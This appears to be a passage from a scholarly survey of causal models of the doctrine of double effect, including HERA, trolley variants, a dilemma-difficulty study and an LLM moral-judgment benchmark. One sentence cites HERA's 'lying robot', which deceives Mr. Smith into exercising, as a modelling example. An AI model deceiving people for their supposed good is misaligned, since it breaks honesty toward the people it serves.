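In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), the group behind HERA, tested a different feature of their causal agency models. Pulling the lever in the switch case kills someone who would otherwise have been safe, whereas the man the crew throw overboard in the boat case would have drowned anyway. They predicted that people would find dilemmas like the boat case easier.

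Kuhnert and colleagues expected the switch case to feel harder because the two principles that HERA applies alongside double effect disagree about it. The utilitarian principle requires action, while the Pareto principle permits either choice. By contrast, both principles require throwing the man overboard.

They added a third story with the same structure as the switch case. Doctors can give a pregnant woman a treatment that will save her triplets but kill her. Without it, she will live and the triplets will die. Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the three stories in pairs and chose which decision in each pair was harder, assuming that they should aim to save lives.

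| Pair | Choices |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 chose pregnancy, 22 chose boat |
| Trolley or boat | 44 chose trolley, 16 chose boat |
| Pregnancy or trolley | 30 chose each |

The choices went the way the models predicted, but the evidence is weaker than Kuhnert and colleagues suggest. They report the result for pregnancy and boat as significant at the 5% level, though an exact two-sided binomial test on 38 out of 60 gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the threshold. The result for trolley and boat is much stronger. The tie between pregnancy and trolley does not show that the two are equally difficult, because an even split among 60 people is compatible with a true preference of up to about 63% for either one.

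After each choice, participants also used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much harder the chosen dilemma was. The average ratings did not differ significantly between those who had picked one story and those who had picked the other.

The boat case was the only dilemma of its kind in the experiment, so something else about it may have made it easier. For instance, when a boat is about to sink with everyone aboard, it is clear what will happen if nobody acts. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled a similar case, in which the military can shoot down a hijacked plane before it crashes into a populated area, but these comparisons did not include it. The researchers called for a replication with more people and better-balanced stories.

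The study measured perceived difficulty and provides no evidence about double effect, since in HERA's models of the three stories the death is never a means to the rescue. The experiment does weakly support HERA's practice of treating a death that would have happened anyway as different from one that would not.

### Dilemmas written from causal templates

Trolley stories are few and familiar, and small changes of wording can alter the answers. Fränken and colleagues hoped to avoid these problems by having GPT-4 write everyday dilemmas from causal graphs. They varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it resulted from an action or an omission. This gave eight versions of each of 50 stories, which make up the 400-item OffTheRails benchmark.

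Before asking anyone for moral judgments, the researchers had 80 people rate how bad the harms and how good the benefits were in ten of the stories. This checked whether harms used as a means were worse than the matching side effects, which would have confounded the comparison. The ratings showed no credible difference of that kind. The researchers then kept only mild harms and mild benefits, because severe harms had masked the effects of other factors in earlier work. This was sensible for detecting small effects, but it made the harms much milder than the deaths that the doctrine is usually about.

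Fränken and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and Claude-2.1 on the items that people had judged, asking GPT-4 each question 20 times and Claude-2.1 five times. Like the participants, both models gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. Their ratings correlated with people's, more strongly for permissibility than for intention. When rating intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible score.

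A model whose ratings correlate with people's tends to rank the items as they do, but it may still disagree with them about which acts are permissible. The test is also somewhat circular, since GPT-4 wrote the stories that it later judged. And the means stories contain the words "as a means to", so a model or a person could respond to that phrase without working out what causes what. In the story of Noor's park, the phrase misdescribes the causal structure, so anyone or any model relying on it would give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

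These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both models are several generations old. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) still cites the benchmark alongside newer tests, including one built from fables and one from utilitarian dilemmas, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the means and side-effect comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. A useful rerun would leave out the telltale phrase and test by intervention whether the good result in each story would still happen if the harm did not. It would also include pairs like the loop case and man-in-front, for which human answers already exist.

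## How redrawing the model changes the verdict

Modellers can turn the same story into equations in several ways, and their choice can reverse a verdict about double effect. They choose which events get their own variable, where zero falls on the scale of value, and which test of causation to apply. The remodelled loop case and the student example below come from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper. The calculations with HERA are new, and apply its five conditions to cases that Lindner and colleagues either did not model or modelled differently.

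### Being hit and being killed in the loop case

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the loop case with four variables: the lever, TH (the trolley hits the man), D (he dies) and TS (the trolley stops before it reaches the five). The hit causes both the death and the stop, so D = TH and TS = TH. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever scores −1. Roughly, the bystander intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would remove his reason to pull.

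| What we guarantee | Score for leaving the lever | Does he still have a reason to pull? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | Yes |
| The man dies | −6 | Yes |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | No |
| The trolley stops | 0 | No |

He intends the hit and the stop, but not the death.

We can drop TH and let the death itself stop the trolley, so that TS = D. If we then guarantee the death, the trolley stops, and leaving the lever alone scores −1, the same as pulling it. In this model, the bystander intends the man's death, though the track and his values are the same as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent".

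In the switch case, merging the two events makes no difference. The five survive whether or not the trolley hits anyone, so the bystander does not intend the death in either model.

### The student who does not intend to get a job

The choice of variables can also make a good outcome count as unintended, as in an example that Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. If a student studies, she will get good grades, and the grades will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10, so her total is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't. Either reward alone would make her study, and we would normally say she intends both.

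The definition gives a different verdict because it excludes the job as superfluous. If we guarantee only the job, not studying scores 10, and she still studies for the sake of the grades. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows from them, so not studying scores 20 and she no longer has a reason to study.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. This works only if the 10 points move from the grades to the accomplishment. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job then makes not studying worth 20, while guaranteeing only one makes it worth 10. The pair is therefore a smallest set, so she intends both. If the points stay on the grades, guaranteeing the pair makes not studying worth only 10, and she still does not intend to get the job.

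The verdict also depends on how burdensome studying is. If studying itself had a utility of −12, it would score 8 overall, and a guaranteed job worth 10 would be enough to stop her from studying. Even the original model would then imply that she intends to get the job. This result is odd, because the only change is that her course got harder.

### The footbridge case under HERA's conditions

In the footbridge case, let a be the push, d the man's death and f the deaths of the five. As in HERA's model of the switch case, the man's death has value −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the five have value −5 and their survival +5. The bystander intends to push the man and to save the five. A further variable, h, can stand for the trolley hitting the man.

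| Model | Equations | Value of h | Total | HERA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death stops the trolley | d := a, f := ¬d | (no h) | 4 | Forbidden |
| A neutral hit stops the trolley | h := a, d := h, f := ¬h | 0 | 4 | Permitted |
| A harmful hit stops the trolley | h := a, d := h, f := ¬h | −1 | 3 | Forbidden |

All the differences in verdict come from condition 4, which says that nothing bad may cause anything good. In the model without h, if we force d to be false after the push, the five die. The death therefore causes the rescue, and HERA forbids the push.

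In the model with a neutral hit, if d is forced to be false, the man survives the collision but the trolley still stops, so his death causes nothing good. The hit does cause the rescue, but a hit worth 0 is not bad. The push also passes the other four conditions, so HERA permits it. Giving the hit a value of −1 makes it a bad cause of a good result, and HERA forbids the push again.

The designers in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* lean towards the same repair for the smart home that would not evacuate people in a fire, making the lights neutral and moving the −1 to the electricity used. This is not quite enough in the paper's simplified model, where the home intends only that the lights be on and that people leave. Neither has a positive value, so condition 3 fails until someone adds "people are safe" to the intentions. Moving the negative value seems innocent for an electricity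 bill but outrageous for a man on a bridge. Condition 4 cannot accept one and reject the other, because it depends only on the equations and on which values are positive or negative.

### Why the equations cannot separate the footbridge from the switch

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) recommends that in a trolley model the agent's action should affect the trolley's movement, and not people's lives directly. In the switch case, this means adding a variable t for the trolley taking the side track, so the equations become t := a, d := t and f := ¬t. With h in place of t, these are the equations of the footbridge case with a neutral hit. The values are also the same, so HERA and any other program given only this information must return the same verdict for both cases.

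In the switch case, the causal paths to the rescue and the death separate after the trolley changes track but before it reaches anyone. In the footbridge case, they separate only after the trolley has hit the man. The hit happens to him, while the change of track does not. A program can use this difference only if the model records whom each event affects.

The Kantian models in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* do record this. Under one of the paper's two readings, an action treats someone as a means if it leads to an event that affects that person and causes one of the agent's goals. If the modeller specifies that the hit affects the man, the push treats him as a means. None of the goals benefits him, so the principle forbids the push even when the hit is neutral rather than bad. It permits throwing the switch, because the five would still live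 if the man on the side track survived.

The modeller still has to decide what affects whom. If the modeller specified that the trolley's change of track affects the man on the side track, the Kantian principle would forbid pulling the switch as well.

### Where zero falls on the utility scale

HERA's worked examples give survival a positive value. One could just as naturally treat a death as bad and survival as normal, worth 0. Throwing the switch then has a total value of −1 + 0 = −1, so it fails condition 5, which requires a total above zero. It also fails condition 3, because saving the five no longer counts as a positive result. HERA therefore forbids throwing the switch.

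A modeller could also give one point for each survivor and nothing for a death, as Kleiman-Weiner does in his thesis. Then nothing in the story counts as bad, and condition 4 is always met. The table shows the results of all three scales for the switch case and for the footbridge model in which the death stops the trolley.

| Value of each death | Value of each survival | Throw the switch | Push the man |
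|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Permitted | Forbidden (condition 4) |
| −1 | 0 | Forbidden (conditions 3 and 5) | Forbidden (conditions 3 and 5) |
| 0 | +1 | Permitted | Permitted |

A utilitarian would act whichever scale is used, because acting scores higher than refraining on all three: 4 against −4 on the first, −1 against −5 on the second, and 5 against 1 on the third. Doubling the scores on the second scale and adding 6 gives those on the first. Changes of this kind never affect which option scores higher, so they don't change what counts as intended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which only compares options. HERA's version of double effect requires more than a comparison, because it classifies each result as good, bad or neutral.

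One way to set the zero point is to compare each person's fate with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The five would have died and the man would have lived, so saving the five is a gain of 5 and his death is a loss of 1. HERA then permits pulling the switch and forbids pushing the man, as it does on its original scale. But this method depends on whether doing nothing is the right default.

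The wording of a variable can have the same effect as moving the zero. Juno, the later version of HERA described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, assigns values to variables but not to their negations, and adds up the values of the consequences that come true. If the variables are "the man dies" and "the five die", throwing the switch scores −1 and fails. If they are "the man lives" and "the five live", throwing the switch scores 5 and passes, but the push also passes, because no variable represents anything bad.

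### Throwing three people overboard to save one

In HERA's boat case, the crew throw one doomed man into the sea to save three others. HERA permits this whether or not it counts his death as something the crew caused. The causal test matters more if we reverse the numbers. Suppose the boat will stay afloat only if the crew throw three people overboard. Those three will drown and the fourth will live. If the crew do nothing, all four will drown.

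Let a be throwing the three overboard. The other variables are:

- s := ¬a (the boat sinks unless the crew throw them out)
- d3 := a ∨ s (the three die if the crew throw them out or the boat sinks)
- d1 := s (the fourth dies if the boat sinks)

The deaths of the three have a value of −3 and the survival of the fourth has a value of +1. The crew intend to save the fourth.

The crew do not cause the three deaths under the but-for test, because if a is false, the boat sinks and the three drown anyway. The only valuable or harmful consequence of the crew's action is that the fourth person lives, so the total is 1 and HERA permits the throw.

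The Halpern-Pearl test lets us hold s at its actual value, so that the boat stays afloat, and then set a to false. The three now live, so throwing them out was an actual cause of their deaths. The total is −3 + 1 = −2, which fails condition 5, so HERA forbids the throw. The deaths are still not a means under either test, because the fourth person would live even if the three survived in the water.

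The Halpern-Pearl test gives a better account of who killed whom, since the crew did drown three people. But its verdict is hard to defend, because following it would leave the fourth person to die without saving the others. HERA uses one test to decide both which harms are means and whether the good outweighs the bad. A modeller could instead use the wider Halpern-Pearl test for the first question and a comparison with the alternative for the second.

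The but-for test can also excuse acts it shouldn't. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* gives the example of someone who shoots a man already about to die of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the man's death, so HERA would not count the death against the shooter. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* argues that programs for ethical reasoning need a causal test that can handle overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

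The result of condition 4 also depends on which test is used. Suppose the loop case includes a barrier that would have saved the five if the trolley had missed the man. Under the but-for test, his death was not needed, so HERA would permit turning the trolley. Under the Halpern-Pearl test, HERA would forbid turning it, provided the model has no separate variable for the trolley hitting the man.

### The problem of closeness

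Treating the hit as neutral changes the footbridge verdict because the bystander needs the man to be hit but does not need him to die. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote a similar example from Philippa Foot, in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave. The explorers trapped behind him have dynamite and might claim that they do not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line.

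Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. The neutral-hit model represents the push this way. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that this threatens the whole doctrine because, if intentions are this fine-grained, in nearly every situation an agent need not intend harm. The doctrine then needs a criterion for when an intended effect is so close to a harm that the harm can't count as incidental, and such a criterion has proved extremely hard to specify.

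The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution to the closeness problem has emerged. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of this objection may be a dilemma built from two existing versions, and that this dilemma remains unsolved.

### Counting the hit as a harm

The simplest reply, the harmful-hit model, treats being hit by a trolley as bad in itself, whether or not it kills. This resembles John Mikhail's proposal that people have an unspoken rule against battery. The model gives the expected verdict on the footbridge case, and it would also rule out the killing in Foot's explorers case, since being blown to pieces is clearly bad in itself.

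But HERA's ban on harmful means is absolute, so counting every bodily injury as a harm makes it forbid surgery. Suppose a doctor amputates a leg to stop an infection, where losing the leg is worth −1 and survival is worth +5. If we force the leg to stay on, the patient dies, so the harmful loss of the leg is a cause of the patient's survival and HERA forbids the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses amputation to show that causing harm as a means is often acceptable. The Kantian principle handles this case better because it permits amputation when the patient also benefits from the goal.

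Warren Quinn proposed a different repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result. The harm itself need not be useful. The man on the footbridge fits this description because the bystander involves him in a collision that kills him, but the man on the side track in the switch case does not. Quinn did not prohibit this kind of harm absolutely, but required a larger benefit to justify it. One problem is that his category also includes the soldier who throws himself on a grenade, whom the doctrine usually excuses.

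*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* tests whether an effect is a means by removing entities instead of events. One effect is a means to another if the second no longer occurs when we remove the entities involved in the first. If we remove the man from the track, the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means to saving them. Adding a neutral hit to the model doesn't change this verdict, because the man is removed either way.

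This test can also go wrong depending on how we describe the effect. Suppose the effect we test is "the trolley hits the man". If we apply the definition literally, we remove the trolley as well as the man, and then nothing threatens the five. They survive, so the hit counts as a side effect.

### Rules for apt models

Another reply is to restrict which models are acceptable. The philosopher Jenn McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, asks what makes a model "apt" for working out what caused what. She starts from rules that researchers in this area generally accept:

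- A variable's values must exclude one another and cover all the alternatives.
- Different variables must stand for distinct events, not the same event under two names.
- The model must be accurate, so what its equations imply about what would have happened must be true.

Surveying such rules in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald adds a related proposal that every combination of the variables' values should be possible. This rules out some attempts to excuse a harm by redescribing it. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a magnate tells you to sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You say you intended to kill a mammal, not a human. A model with separate variables for killing a mammal and killing a human breaks the rule, because nobody can kill a human without killing a mammal. If a single variable represents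 both, the killing is both bad and intended.

The rule also blocks a similar excuse for HERA's lying robot, that Mr. Smith's belief motivates him to exercise while its falsity is merely a side effect. He can't have a false belief without having a belief, so the two variables are not independent.

Under the rules, the verdict on the loop trolley case depends on whether the man could survive being hit. If he could, a model that merges being hit and dying into one variable is inaccurate, because it implies that the trolley would run on if he lived. The modeller then needs separate variables, and the bystander does not intend the death. If he could not survive, "hit but alive" is an impossible combination, so the modeller has to merge the variables, and the bystander does intend the death.

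The verdict therefore depends largely on what counts as possible. McDonald argues that this depends partly on which background facts we allow to vary. For example, the left and right tracks can both be occupied at once only if we allow for a second train. Some philosophers would restrict models to "serious" possibilities, to avoid saying that the plants died because the Queen failed to water them. Perhaps surviving a speeding trolley is not a serious possibility either. But anyone who uses this restriction to condemn the push needs a reason for it that does not assume the push is wrong.

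McDonald contributes a rule about which intermediate events a model must include. It addresses cases where the same equations fit two stories with different causes. In one story, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window simultaneously. In the other, the bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that the assassin never poisoned. The equations match because the window breaks if either child throws, and the man lives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. Yet Billy's throw seems to be a cause and the antidote does not.

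She argues that the coffee model leaves out whether the antidote neutralises any poison. This depends on whether the assassin uses poison, and it affects whether the man lives, but poison also affects his survival directly. She says a model must include an event that carries only part of one variable's influence on another, but may leave out an event that carries all of it.

This rule determines the verdict in the altered boat case. Throwing the three overboard affects their survival in two ways, directly and by keeping the boat afloat, so the model must include a variable for the sinking. Without that variable, the three die in the model whatever the crew do, and the Halpern-Pearl test has nothing to hold fixed. The crew would then not count as having caused the deaths, and HERA would permit the throw.

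The same rule is little help in the footbridge case. The push affects both the death and the rescue only through the hit, so the rule lets the modeller leave the hit out. This leaves d := a and f := ¬a, the original model of the switch case, and HERA permits the push. McDonald designed the rule for analysing causation, where omitting such a step causes no problems. For double effect, the omitted step may be the one that matters morally, so modellers would also need a rule requiring them to include every harm.

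No complete set of rules for judging whether a model is apt is generally accepted. McDonald grants that aptness may be "more of an art than a science", but she thinks it is too early to concede this.

### Finer-grained intentions

*Hyperintensional Intention* argues that an agent can intend one thing without intending another that she knows will happen if and only if the first does. In one of its examples, a railway clerk has 48 tickets, one for each train that leaves either of two platforms in a day. A customer asks for train (2;13), which the clerk knows is the only train that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. She intends to hand over the ticket for train (2;13), but she isn't concerned with the time or platform and doesn't intend either.

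In this logic, an agent intends something if it holds in every situation where her intention succeeds and is also at least a partial solution to the problem she is trying to solve. The paper proves that one of two equivalent statements can be such a solution when the other is not. Its proof uses an abstract model that we can apply to the loop case. Suppose one problem is how to stop the trolley, which the hit helps to solve, and another is how to get rid of the man, which the death solves. A bystander working only on the first problem intends the hit and not the death, even if each is certain to accompany the other. Someone trying to solve both problems intends both the hit and the death.

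This gives a principled reason for separating the hit from the death, even for someone who thinks the hit is always fatal. But it does not show that the push is wrong. If the bystander really does not intend the death, the push can violate the doctrine only through something he does intend, so the doctrine's defenders still have to explain what is wrong with the hit. The modeller must also decide whether the bystander was solving "how to stop the trolley" or "how to stop the trolley with this man's body", because the logic takes the agent's problem as given.

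### A probability for each model

A program can keep several models, each with a probability, instead of choosing one. HERA does this when people's values are uncertain. Lindner and colleagues call such a set a *doxastic causal agency model*. If a modeller gives the neutral-hit and harmful-hit models of the footbridge a probability of 0.5 each, the program computes a probability of 0.5 that the push is permissible.

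The program can learn from people's reactions. Lindner and colleagues assume that someone condemns a thing with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose someone condemns a collision that injured a person without killing anyone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the neutral-hit model falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2, and so does the probability that the push is permissible. A second condemnation lowers both to about 0.06.

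How much the program learns also depends on its moral principle. Suppose the robot that is unsure about cakes and deaths sees someone praise a cake. Its belief that baking is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under double effect, but stays at 0.5 under the utilitarian principle, because killing three people might still be better than baking.

Assigning a probability to each model shows how uncertain we are about which is right, which a single model can't do. But people's condemnation of a death can't settle whether the hit needs its own variable. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.5 each to a model in which the death stops the trolley and a model in which the hit is a separate, neutral variable. Both treat death as bad, so both give a probability of 0.8 that someone will condemn a death. Because the predictions are the same, each model's probability stays at 0.5 however many condemnations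 are recorded.

Seeing a person survive a collision would be relevant evidence, but the published update rule covers only praise and condemnation. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions for future work. Even a rule that covered this uncertainty would need a starting probability for each model, and it could never raise the probability of a model left off the list. Evidence can move the probability that people survive collisions towards 0 or 1 because that is a factual question. There may be no fact about whether a fatal hit is one event or two, in which case assigning a probability of 0.5 would mean only that the modeller could not decide.
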